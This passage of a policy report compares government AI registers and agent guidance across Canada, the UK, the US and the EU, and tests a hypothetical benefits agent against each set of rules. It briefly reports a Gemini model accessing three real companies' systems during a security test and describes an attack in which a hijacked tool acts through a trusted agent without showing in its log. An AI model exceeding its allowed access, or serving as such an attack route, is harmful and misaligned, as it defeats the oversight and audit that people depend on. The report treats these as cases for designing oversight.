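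Much of this difference is legitimate, because the register lists AI of any kind, while the directive covers only software that plays a part in decisions about clients. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 register entries and found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees. Many of these systems translate, search or draft, which the directive doesn't cover.

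Some tools for employees probably assist administrative decisions, so that percentage is not the share outside the directive. For example, officers at the border agency use software that scores the risk of low-value packages, and officers in the employment department use a tool that highlights "essential details" in employers' requests to hire foreign workers.

Timing explains part of the rest. About 44% of the systems were in development, and an assessment is not due until just before production. Another 39%, or roughly 160, were in production. Some of those, such as the revenue agency's tool for detecting suspicious transactions, belong to exempt bodies. Others may be older than the directive, because the government says it has used AI since 1994.

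A complete set of assessments would also include systems that do not belong on the AI register, because a rule engine that contains officials' judgement needs an assessment even if it does not count as AI. Chinook may be such a system. Das and colleagues did not find it on the register under that name and treat its absence as serious, but leaving it off would be consistent with the immigration department's denial that Chinook is AI.

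Some of the difference is probably non-compliance, but nobody has measured how much. Das and colleagues cite research that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This does not show that the other 291 broke any rule, because the figure does not separate tools that needed an assessment from tools that did not. To measure compliance, someone would have to remove the exempt systems from the roughly 160 in production, decide which of the rest assist a decision about a client, and look for an assessment of each. The register's entries alone do not include enough detail about how officials use each system to do this.

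The way the register was compiled also limits what it covers. The Government of Canada explains that officials drew on existing material, including impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and descriptions of personal data holdings, and that departments then validated the data. Systems that were already documented therefore had a good chance of appearing. An agent that a caseworker builds in an afternoon has no such documentation, and the register excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products such as virtual assistants. The Government of Canada also describes some entries as incomplete.

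A second version is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government consulted the public between January and March on what to add.

### The United Kingdom: from six records to 125

The UK's transparency standard was voluntary at first, and few organisations used it. By 8 May 2025, 59 records had been published, 53 of them in the previous twelve months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By early 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

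This growth comes more from departments catching up on their records than from new software. From March 2024, the Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, asked each organisation to map its algorithmic tools and then write a record for each one in scope. It set a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025, and it reports that departments met the target.

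The target excludes arm's-length bodies, although the mandate covers many of them, and tools launched after March 2025. It also counts only tools that somebody identified, so a department that mapped its tools carelessly could still meet it. The Government Digital Service began offering support sessions in July 2025 to help public bodies with the mapping, but it has not published an estimate of how many tools those bodies missed.

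Some of the published records go beyond what the standard requires. One describes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts, which makes no decisions about people. Camden Council in London has published a record on a tool that identifies tenants falling behind with rent, although the mandate does not cover councils. Others are closer to the core of the standard, such as a model that selects vehicle testing garages for inspection and a system that issues energy bill rebates without requiring an application.

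In March 2026 the government evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. The Government Digital Service describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records that provided insights for future reporting, but its summary gives no results. An analysis of the records alone could show whether they are complete and readable, but finding out whether they increase readers' trust in the government would require asking readers.

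### The United States: 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact

The American inventory is by far the longest. Its consolidated list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses as of 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% increase, while other outlets reported about 70%. The first figure compares the new total with 1,757, an early count for 2024, and the second uses the final 2024 count of 2,133.

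The increase in AI uses listed in the government's inventory doesn't measure how much more AI the government uses, because it partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for over a quarter of the government-wide increase. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out.

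Agencies marked 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, under the previous administration's categories, they had marked 351 uses, or 16.5%, as affecting rights or safety, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Departments of Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services, which reported the most uses, marked two of its 447 as high-impact.

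The lower share could reflect a narrower definition, a narrower reading of that definition, or a different mix of uses. NASA's several hundred research projects, for example, lower the percentage even if agencies reclassify nothing. Following the same uses from one year to the next gives better evidence.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,332 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by name, identifier and description, with uncertain pairs reviewed by hand. Of the 272 matched uses labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 became high-impact, 16 became "presumed high-impact" uses that the agency had determined were not high-impact, and 28 became ordinary uses. Brookings matched uses by agency and name and similarly found that 85% kept the stricter label. The new definition therefore changed the status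 of about one in six of these uses.

The agencies' reasons suggest that their interpretation of the definition mattered as well as its wording. In the 2025 list, agencies decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, and they had to justify each decision in writing. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among 109 justifications. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its justifications, restating OMB's definition and asserting that the use does not meet it. Agencies gave no explanation for most of the 28 uses they placed directly in the ordinary category, because the form did not ask for one.

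The 2025 list also has two Justice Department entries for PATTERN, which produces risk scores for reoffending. Under the same definition, the Office of Justice Programs marked it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may use the scores differently, in which case both could be right, but the entries don't include this explanation.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, said it can be hard to tell whether an AI output is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. PATTERN supports that view, because neither of the two offices could easily deny that its risk score is part of the process, whatever they think about whether it is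 a principal basis.

### Office assistants in the lists

The American inventory gives the least detail about the use most likely to resemble the caseworker's Monday morning ranking. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report twenty common commercial uses collectively, such as summarising a long report, drafting documents or sorting incoming email. An agency states once whether it does each of these, but it must still list any high-impact use separately, whatever product is involved.

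Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in that collective file, and 86.7% said they used commercial AI to summarise long reports. The file had no questions about the data involved or who checks the results. Ranking benefit claims is not one of the file's twenty tasks, so it should have its own entry. FedScoop quoted an OMB official as saying that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

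### Counting rule engines, models and agents

None of the larger lists has a complete breakdown of its systems by type. The table shows the latest dated total for each list and what is known about its types of system.

| List | Latest count | Rule engines, models, language-model tools and agents |
|---|---|---|
| California's inventory | 8 systems, June 2026 | From their descriptions: five models that score or classify, one set of scoring rules, two language-model tools, no agents |
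| Canada's AI Register | 409 systems, November 2025 | No count by type; language processing and generative AI are the most common capabilities |
| Canada's published impact assessments | 22, August 2024 | No count |
| UK transparency records | 125, early 2026 | No count |
| US federal inventory | 3,611 uses, April 2026 | Nearly every entry names a technique; no published total for agents |

The California count is based on a reading of short official descriptions, and the parole tool is a borderline case. Like a rule engine, it matches the severity of a violation against a risk level and recommends a response, but the risk level comes from a statistical score. The tool is on the list, while the health care funding portal, which uses no statistics, is not.

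On the 2025 US inventory form, agencies had to choose a technique from a fixed list that includes classical machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI, so uses can be counted by technique. Das and colleagues report shares by subject, and found that classical machine learning made up 70.2% of science uses and generative AI 58.2% of IT uses. Rule engines should not appear in the inventory, because OMB's definition excludes them.

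A total for agents would need caution anyway, because the field allows only one choice. The agent in the disability case, which also calls a fraud model, could reasonably go under any of the three options. An agency that calls its product an "assistant" might never consider the agentic option.

The best official count of language-model tools runs only through 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined eleven agencies' inventories in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Generative AI uses rose from 32 of 571 entries (about 6%) in 2023 to 282 of 1,110 (about 25%) in 2024. GAO chose agencies that had publicly reported generative AI, so the share across the whole government was probably lower.

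### What the audits tested

Most of the audits are American. In a review published in December 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Earlier research found that about half or more of federal agencies had not published a required inventory. After OMB's 2024 memorandum, nearly half of the agencies' compliance plans did not explain how the agencies would make their inventories comprehensive. Das and colleagues summarise all three findings.

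Agencies now publish inventories, but Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally rebuilt from OMB's file in August 2026, lists an established way to appeal for only 16 of 445 high-impact uses. Another 317 have no answer to the question. OMB requires an answer only once a use is fully deployed, so the share is better measured against deployed uses. About 227 of the 445 were deployed, going by the percentages in Das and colleagues. If all 16 were among them, 7% of deployed uses had an established appeal route, which is still very low for systems that agencies call high-impact.

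Missing answers in these files are also concentrated. Das and colleagues found 102 deployed high-impact uses with no answer on potential impacts, 94 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department had described its Care Assessment Needs score in detail, including its use of race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it still reported the score, which the definition covered in both years, but left those questions blank.

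These audits all examine what agencies wrote down, so they cannot count a use that nobody entered. To find such a use, an auditor needs a second source. In California, reporters compared the state's empty list with what the corrections and employment departments had already disclosed elsewhere, and the omissions were obvious. Das and colleagues describe a study in which Lurie and colleagues compared the American inventory with two other kinds of federal notice, one on personal records and one on information collected from the public. Lurie and colleagues found the matching difficult because systems lack permanent identifiers and the sources describe them at different levels of detail.

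An auditor with two sources can estimate how many systems are missing from both. Suppose a department's privacy assessments mention 60 decision systems and its contracts mention 40, with 20 in both. The contracts then cover a third of the systems in the privacy assessments. If they also cover a third of all the department's systems, the total is 120. The two sources together list 80, so about 40 are in neither.

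The method assumes that a system listed in one source is no more likely to appear in the other. But a large purchased system tends to have both a contract and a privacy assessment, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. An agent that a caseworker built would have neither. For agents, the more useful second source is the log of the software that staff use to build them.

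## Guidance written for AI agents

Since 2025, several governments have published documents specifically about AI agents. The older rules still apply, and their scope definitions are unchanged. Most of the new advice covers how to run an agent safely, such as which tools to give it and how to stop it. There is less guidance for officials on whether an agent's work on a benefit claim counts as an automated decision.

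### Canada's four levels of autonomy

Canada's 2026 guide on agents is the most complete of these documents. The Government of Canada defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive and act on its environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals, and that adapts as its inputs change. The agent in the disability case clearly meets this definition.

The guide also defines "agentic AI", in two ways. The body text defines it as a system of "one or multiple coordinated AI agents" that can break down tasks, use external tools and pursue goals over long periods with limited human supervision. The glossary gives the same definition without the words "one or", so it requires at least two agents. Under the glossary definition, the disability agent working alone is an AI agent but not agentic AI.

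This looks like a drafting error, because both of the guide's case studies are about a single agent. It does little harm in the guide, whose main principles apply to any AI agent. But if officials later copied the glossary into the directive, a department could use one agent to process every claim and not be covered by the definition.

The guide illustrates levels of autonomy with four ways of scheduling a meeting. The last column of the table applies those levels to the woman's claim, where the medical report is eighteen months old.

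| Level | Scheduling a meeting | The out-of-date medical report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person sends the invitations | The agent points out the date to the caseworker |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software drafts an invitation for approval | The agent drafts a letter asking for a new report |
| 3. High autonomy | Software schedules the meeting from a general instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user | The agent sends the letter and notifies the caseworker |
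| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Software watches for changes, reschedules within set limits and passes on exceptions | The agent also sends reminders, extends the deadline and passes on claims that get no reply |

These levels do not determine whether the directive applies. The directive covers technology that assists judgement, so even a Level 1 agent can be in scope if it assesses the contents of the report, while a Level 4 agent that only arranges staff meetings is out of scope. The guide also does not set different safeguards for the four levels.

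The numbering could also cause confusion, because the directive already has impact levels from I to IV and "Level 3" could refer to either scale. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at impact Level III, whereas an agent at autonomy Level 3 acts first and notifies someone afterwards. A department with an impact Level III system therefore cannot let an autonomy Level 3 agent issue refusals.

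The guide tells officials to "always consult on whether" the directive applies, and its design-stage checklist repeats this. It gives no worked example of how to decide this, although the ticket-closing case would have been a natural one. Officials can send questions to the Treasury Board secretariat, which also looks after the directive. This is sensible for a single department's question, but a private answer does not help other departments, and the published guide to the directive's scope does not mention agents.

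### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

The more useful part of the Canadian guide is a pair of principles that apply whether or not the directive does.

**Bounded autonomy** means that an agent runs within explicit limits on its data, tools and permissions. Users should see a label such as "read only" or "draft only", with a short list of what the agent can and cannot do. By default the agent should only view and draft, and it should get permission to send or update only for the specific step that needs it. Each agent needs a named owner, who is also responsible for any agents it creates.

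**Recoverability** means staff can pause or stop the agent and return its work to a safe state. The stop switch has to be outside the agent, and the log has to be in a system the agent cannot change. Where staff cannot fully undo an action, they should get previews and approvals. The Government of Canada also wants lawyers to identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody could reverse its actions.

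Together, these principles require a person to confirm any action that changes a system's state, such as sending a letter or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. An agent may add a tag to the woman's file without confirmation. It may not close her claim without confirmation, because the effect on her is not low, although a caseworker could reopen the claim with one click. The rule applies whether or not closing a file counts as an administrative decision.

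Recoverability mostly measures the department's recovery, so it can miss delays to claimants. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 2 of the 200 claims it handles each day, and the department notices after 20 working days. Staff can reopen all 40 in a few minutes. The guide suggests tracking the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases, and the first two would look excellent. But the 40 claimants have already lost about ten working days on average, and some may have given up. To detect this harm, a department would have to record each claimant's delay.

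### The Commission's answer: no definition needed

In its published answer on agents, the European Commission says the AI Act does not need a legal definition of "AI agent" because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents. No legal definition of the term exists. The Commission notes that people use it for different kinds of software and that the line between agents and other AI is still moving. There is broad agreement only that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment.

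As a result, the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities already apply to agents, and compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people or generate content. A claimant who messages a department's agent should therefore learn that she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These rules do not entitle her to an explanation of the result of her claim, and the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

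The answer also covers the model inside the agent. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must consider its use in agents when managing risks. These duties fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google. They do little for a benefits claimant, whose problem is more likely to be a missing insurance payment than a dangerous model.

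Even for the largest models, people dispute whether the existing rules are enough. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test. Legal experts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) question how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. By October the lab incidents had become the first enforcement test of the rules, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

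The main difficulty for a department is that the Commission's answer establishes that an agent is an AI system but does not explain when one becomes high-risk. The classification guidelines go further, with their rule on combined systems, but they are still a draft.

### The United Kingdom: engineering advice, and a code to come

The Government Digital Service's technical guidance series, *AI Insights*, includes several articles on agents, written for officials who build or buy software. The first were added in April 2025.

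The main guidance, the Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* (2025) article on agentic AI, describes agents as small, specialised pieces of software that can make decisions and work alone or together. It separates them from "legacy agents", which follow fixed steps in response to events. In the newer kind, a language model helps to plan the steps. The article acknowledges that programmers could build much of the same flexibility with ordinary code, but the code would become harder to maintain as it grew. The distinction therefore depends more on how engineers built the software than on how it affects people.

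The article's examples come from online shopping. It lists as a benefit of agents that an overloaded system may defer some operations until it is less busy. A shopper would hardly notice, but in a benefits office, an agent that deferred complex disability claims would be reordering the queue, as in the earlier example where the woman's wait grew from 30 days to 120. The UK's transparency policy could require a published record of such a tool. The Government Digital Service runs the transparency standard, but its article on agents does not mention it.

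A second article, Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* (2026) piece on integrated agents, is the closest any government has come to dealing with the agent a caseworker builds in an afternoon. Its authors worry about "shadow IT", meaning software that staff run without authorisation. They want the following steps before such an agent handles live data:

- someone checks that it is safe to run;
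- a manager or responsible officer approves it in writing;
- administrators add it to an internal inventory, with a detailed description of its behaviour.

Audits should follow, and no agent of this kind should make a critical decision without human expertise. If departments did all this, the inventory would include the agent that ranks forty claims each morning, and a manager would have signed it off. But the manager would not have to ask whether the agent sorts or assesses members of the public, which decides whether the transparency standard applies. The inventory is also internal, and the article leaves detailed policies to each team or department.

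The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has concentrated on the law. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO predicted more automated decision-making as agents take on complex tasks, and warned that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly. Data protection law already requires a specific purpose for using personal data, and "handle disability claims" may not be specific enough for an agent that can open any file.

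The regulator also appears to want organisations to look beyond solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the regulator recommends assessing when an agent may make or contribute to a decision about someone. The statutory safeguards apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, but a department can hardly judge that until it knows which steps the agent took.

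The ICO points out that the report is not official guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) announced plans for a code of practice on AI and for dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27. In October, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO then ran a call for evidence on agents until 20 November, which Rijo (2026) describes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The call's six themes included logging and who counts as the controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

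### The United States: a category on a form

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget covers agents through the "agentic AI" option on the 2025 inventory form and has not changed its definitions. Its instructions define an "AI use case" but not an agent.

Choosing the agentic option has no consequences, so a high-impact agent gets the same follow-up questions as a high-impact fraud model, including whether the agency has tested it, assessed its impact and set up a way to appeal. The question most relevant to an agent's particular risks is whether it has an appropriate fail-safe. No field records which tools the agent can use or which actions it can take without approval, so the public entry for an agent that drafts refusals could look much like the entry for one that sends them.

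Federal record-keeping guidance has a related gap. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* listed five common uses of AI in agencies: asking questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. In each, a person makes a request and gets an answer, with no agent involved.

Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material counts as a record depends on circumstances, such as whether the agency relied on it in making a decision. Some records are "intermediary", and an agency may destroy them once the next record exists. That works for successive drafts of a press release, but it is riskier when an agent turns a 60-page file into a summary and the summary into a refusal letter. The summary may be the only place where anyone can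 see that the insurance payment was left out, so an office that treated it as intermediary could delete the best evidence of the mistake. The Canadian guide's requirement for a log that the agent cannot alter is safer for claimants.

### The security agencies' joint guidance

Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States published joint guidance on agents in spring 2026. The American notices date it to 30 April (NSA (2026)) and 1 May (CISA (2026)). Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) defines agentic AI as one or more agents that depend on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret the world, make decisions and act. The short summary in Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* refers only to agents that rely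 on large language models, so an agent built on another kind of AI model would fit the full text but not the summary.

The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A disability claim is neither, because it involves medical records and somebody's income. Yet the Canadian government's own guide lists reviewing applications against eligibility rules as a possible use of agents. The two are just about compatible, since the guide also advises departments to start with low-risk internal work and keep final decisions with officials. A department that follows the agencies' security advice strictly would not use an agent on the claim at all.

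The agencies also give an example of an attack that an agent's audit log would not reveal. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because every action came from the trusted agent. To prevent this, the organisation would have to check the agent's permission each time it acts.

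In August the UK's cyber security agency followed with its own interim guidance, which formal guidance will replace. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance begins with how much autonomy the agent needs, from only making suggestions to acting entirely alone, and warns organisations not to rely on the safety features built into the model.

### Five definitions, four cases

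The definitions of "agentic AI" do not all cover the same software. The table shows whether each document's use of the term covers each of four cases, based on a reading of the texts. The ICO's definition is taken from Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) and covers large language models and similar models that developers have connected to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems.

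| Case | Canada's guide, main text | Canada's guide, glossary | Government Digital Service | ICO | Joint security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent handles the disability claim alone | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent, with a caseworker approving every step | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| A caseworker's ranking agent, built in an office suite | Probably | No | No; an "agent interface" | Yes | Probably |
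| Robotic process automation | No | No | No | No | No |

The second row shows the greatest risk in these definitions. Three of them depend partly on how little a human intervenes, so a department could take an agent outside them by adding an approval button, even if the caseworker approves an action every 20 seconds. The ICO's definition avoids this risk because it depends only on what developers have connected the model to.

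### Read the old terms broadly, or define agents separately?

Governments can bring agents under their rules either by reading existing terms broadly, as the Commission does, or by giving agents their own definition and duties.

One argument for reading old terms broadly is that a claimant who is refused a benefit needs notice, reasons and a way to appeal, whether an agent or a rule engine produced the refusal. Broad terms also apply from the first day an agent is in use. Congress's 2018 definition of AI, for example, covers today's agents without amendment. A department cannot avoid these terms by calling its agent an "assistant", because the name has no legal effect.

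The rules cover agents in principle, but how they apply is uncertain. Departments have to work out for themselves whether closing a file counts as a decision, or whether an agent and the rule engine it calls are one system. Some will be cautious and comply with duties they may not have, but a careless department will conclude that the rules do not apply. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because a department that considers its agent out of scope does not have to publish anything.

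Supporters of a separate definition can argue that agents create risks the older duties were not meant to control. Those duties mostly concern whether a system's output is accurate and unbiased, and whether the department can explain it. Much of the danger of an agent comes from what it is permitted to do. A rule written for agents can require a list of allowed actions, a stop switch and a protected log, without requiring them for a fraud model that only returns a number.

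But terms of this kind go out of date quickly. The Government Digital Service published its article on agentic AI in April 2025 and updated it that December. The AI Act, by contrast, took over three years from proposal to publication. A statute that defined agents by their reliance on large language models might be outdated before its duties took effect.

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published its rules on agents as an addendum to an existing technical standard for government AI, alongside the general policy on AI use. The *Agentic AI addendum* calls for human oversight, continuous evaluation and controls that can roll back an agent's actions.

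This is probably the better design, as long as the broad term determines who gets protection and the narrow term only adds duties. If the definition of an agent is too narrow, the department loses some technical safeguards, but the claimant keeps her notice and her appeal. She would lose both under that definition if the narrow term determined who gets protection.

### Which documents bind anyone

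None of the guidance written for agents gives a claimant a right that she could enforce.

Canada's guide on agents does not state the authority under which officials issued it or list the departments that have to follow it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, by contrast, names the Chief Information Officer as the issuer, cites section 4.1.2 of the Policy on Service and Digital, and identifies the departments covered. The guide on agents sometimes uses "must", for example about monitoring an agent's accuracy, but a department that ignored such an instruction would probably be in breach only if the directive or another rule required the same thing.

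The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary, and the NSA calls the joint guidance an information sheet. The British articles are technical advice. OMB's instructions bind federal agencies, but only to report their uses. National Archives rules on destroying records also have legal force, because agencies may dispose of federal records only under an approved schedule.

The ICO's planned code would carry more legal weight than the existing guidance on agents. British courts must take a statutory data protection code into account where it is relevant, although breaching one is not unlawful in itself. If the code explains when an agent's steps together count as a solely automated decision, it will be the first document on agents that a claimant's lawyer could use effectively.

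### Which gaps remain

The guidance helps most with agents that departments don't know about. The Canadian guide says each agent needs its own identity, and staff should pause, reassign or switch off a departing employee's agents, including personal ones. Together with the British inventory, these measures would give departments most of the list of agents they now lack. They depend on employees declaring the agents they build, unless the department enforces the measures through the software.

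Guidance now covers the replacement of an agent's language model better than before, but a gap remains. A third article in the British series, the Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* paper on agentic workflow, calls for extensive testing whenever the model changes. The Government of Canada calls for a reassessment when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, but its list doesn't include the model. Neither explains when a new model legally makes the agent a new system.

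Canada's guide also uses the term "automation drift" for changes in how staff use a system, such as busy caseworkers no longer opening files, as well as for changes in the system itself. It advises departments to watch for teams that begin to treat rankings or summaries as decisions, and to occasionally have experts do the same tasks by hand for comparison. This comparison would give a department much better evidence about its reviewers than a log of approvals. The guide does not explain the legal consequences if the comparison shows that reviewers are copying the agent.

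This kind of checking takes staff. The Canadian government asks departments to plan how they will pay for oversight and to expect reviewers to tire. In October 2026, however, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an agency cannot staff the checkpoints, the guidance contains little advice beyond giving the agent fewer permissions or not using it. Either choice would remove most of the saving that led the agency to consider an agent.

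## One benefits agent tested against four sets of rules

Suppose officials in a national department designed an AI agent solely to handle disability claims and put it into full service in early 2026. All the numbers in this case are invented.

Out of 1,000 claims, the agent closes 80 as incomplete and recommends approval for 620 and refusal for 300. An officer decides each of the remaining 920 claims and changes nine recommendations from refusal to approval. As a result, 629 people get the benefit, 291 get a refusal, and 80 learn that their claim is closed. According to the log, officers opened the full file for 100 of the 300 proposed refusals, and all nine changes came from those 100.

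The woman with the back injury is one of the 80. Her medical report was eighteen months old, so the agent wrote to her for a newer one. Her doctor had a six-week waiting list, and the agent closed the claim after 30 days without a reply.

### The test, step by step

The table treats each step as if the agent did nothing else and quotes the words that decide each answer. The AI Act column assumes that the high-risk duties already apply, although they do not start until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). In that column, "Exempt" means that the step belongs to the benefits category but passes the filter for minor tasks.

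The last two rows show the same test applied to the older kinds of system. The rule engine refuses 60 claims because the recorded income is 1,800 or more, with no officer involved. The fraud model sends 50 claims to an investigator. All the entries are interpretations, and no court has ruled on a system like this one.

| Step | Canada's directive | US high-impact category | EU AI Act | EU and UK data protection law | UK transparency standard |
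|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and summarises it | In: "summary of relevant client information" | Unclear: "principal basis" | Exempt if the officer must also review the reports: "procedural task" | Out: no "decision" yet | In: "significant influence" |
| Requests a document | Unclear: "judgment" | Usually out: no "significant effect" | Exempt if it flags a gap; high-risk if it makes a "value judgement" | Usually out: not "similarly significant" | Probably in: "directly interact" |
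| Queries databases | In: "information from multiple sources" | Usually out: a tax record is not an AI "output" | Exempt: "existing and factual information" | Out: no "decision" yet | Unclear: "significant influence" |
| Closes 80 claims | Probably in: "potential to affect" | Probably in: "decisions or actions" | High-risk: "effective access" | Probably in: "solely"; "no meaningful human involvement" | In: "significant influence" |
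| Recommends an outcome on 920 | In: "recommending approval or denial" | Probably in: "principal basis" | High-risk: "evaluate the eligibility" | Unclear: "solely"; "no meaningful human involvement" | In: "significant influence" |
| Drafts the letter | Unclear: "drafting documents" | Out if the officer has already decided: "principal basis" | Exempt only after a "previously completed human activity" | Out: the "decision" is elsewhere | Unclear: "significant influence" |
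| *Rule engine refuses 60* | Out if the law fixes every rule: "judgment" | Out: "human-defined rules" | Out: rules defined "solely by natural persons" | In: "solely" | Probably out: "complex algorithms" |
| *Fraud model flags 50* | In: "score" | Probably in: "principal basis" | High-risk: "flagging" | Unclear: "similarly significant" | In: "significant influence" |

In practice the steps are connected. Canada's directive, the AI Act and the UK's transparency standard apply to a whole system or tool, so they cover the whole agent if any one step is in scope. The exemptions in the AI Act column then no longer apply, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked functions as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. Data protection law applies to each decision separately, and the American test applies to particular outputs, so the individual rows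 still matter under those two.

Canada's answer on recommendations is the firmest in the table because the Government of Canada's scope guide lists the activity almost word for word. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a presentation by the official who directs the Treasury Board secretariat's responsible AI team, describes the directive after its latest update as covering systems that "make or support officers in making decisions that impact clients".

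### The 80 closures

Suppose 50 of the closed claims lacked a document that the regulation names, as the woman's did. The other 30 had every document, but the agent judged the medical evidence insufficient and the claimants did not answer its letters.

In Canada, the 30 claims are fairly clearly in scope, because the agent assessed the evidence. For the 50, the department could point to the scope guide, which excludes clerical tasks such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. But the guide describes a check before software moves the form "on to the next step in processing", and a closed claim has no next step. The European Commission's example of an exempt system also assumes that the claim stays open, since the system flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant.

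The woman's case could depend on where the 30-day deadline comes from. If the regulation itself sets the deadline and requires closure, the software is applying a clear legal criterion, much like the age limit that the guide puts out of scope. If officials used their own judgement to choose 30 days, the guide counts software that applies the deadline as in scope. Few claimants could find out which it was. The agent as a whole is covered either way because of its recommendations, but the department still has to know whether a closure is a decision to know whether to explain it.

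Under the American and data protection rules, the department's best argument is that closure does little harm because the woman can apply again. How much harm it does depends on the benefit. If the benefit pays 700 a month from the date of the claim, she loses 1,400 by applying again two months later. Across the whole group, 371 people end up without the benefit, and no officer looked at the claims of 80 of them, more than a fifth.

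### The 300 proposed refusals

Officers changed nine of the 920 recommendations, or 1%. They changed 3% of the recommendations to refuse, which are the ones that hurt people. Neither rate is strong evidence by itself.

The log shows that officers found nine errors in the 100 files they opened. If the agent was wrong equally often in the 200 files they did not open, another 18 people were wrongly refused. The true number could be lower, because officers may have opened the files that looked odd, or higher, if the agent's mistakes tend to produce summaries that look correct.

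The UK test depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in each decision, so the rules on solely automated decisions can cover some of the agent's refusals and not others. They probably don't cover the 91 refusals where an officer read the file, but probably cover most of the other 200. To comply, a department would have to know what the officer did on each claim.

A claimant in the EU could make the same argument and also rely on SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders almost always followed it. Officers here followed 97% of the proposed refusals. The argument is weaker for the 91 people whose files an officer read before refusing their claims, and SCHUFA may not apply to a recommendation that one department both produces and uses.

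In the United States, the agency must presume that deciding benefit eligibility is high-impact. To rebut this, an official would have to write that the agent's output was not the principal basis for refusals in which the officer saw nothing else. Where the officer did read the file, it is unclear whether the summary was the principal basis, because an officer who read the summary first may not have reached an independent view.

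### The letter

Canada's scope guide excludes "drafting documents" as an example of actions that do not affect anyone's rights. But a refusal letter can affect a claimant's rights, because it tells her why she lost and how to appeal, and a bad one can lose her the appeal.

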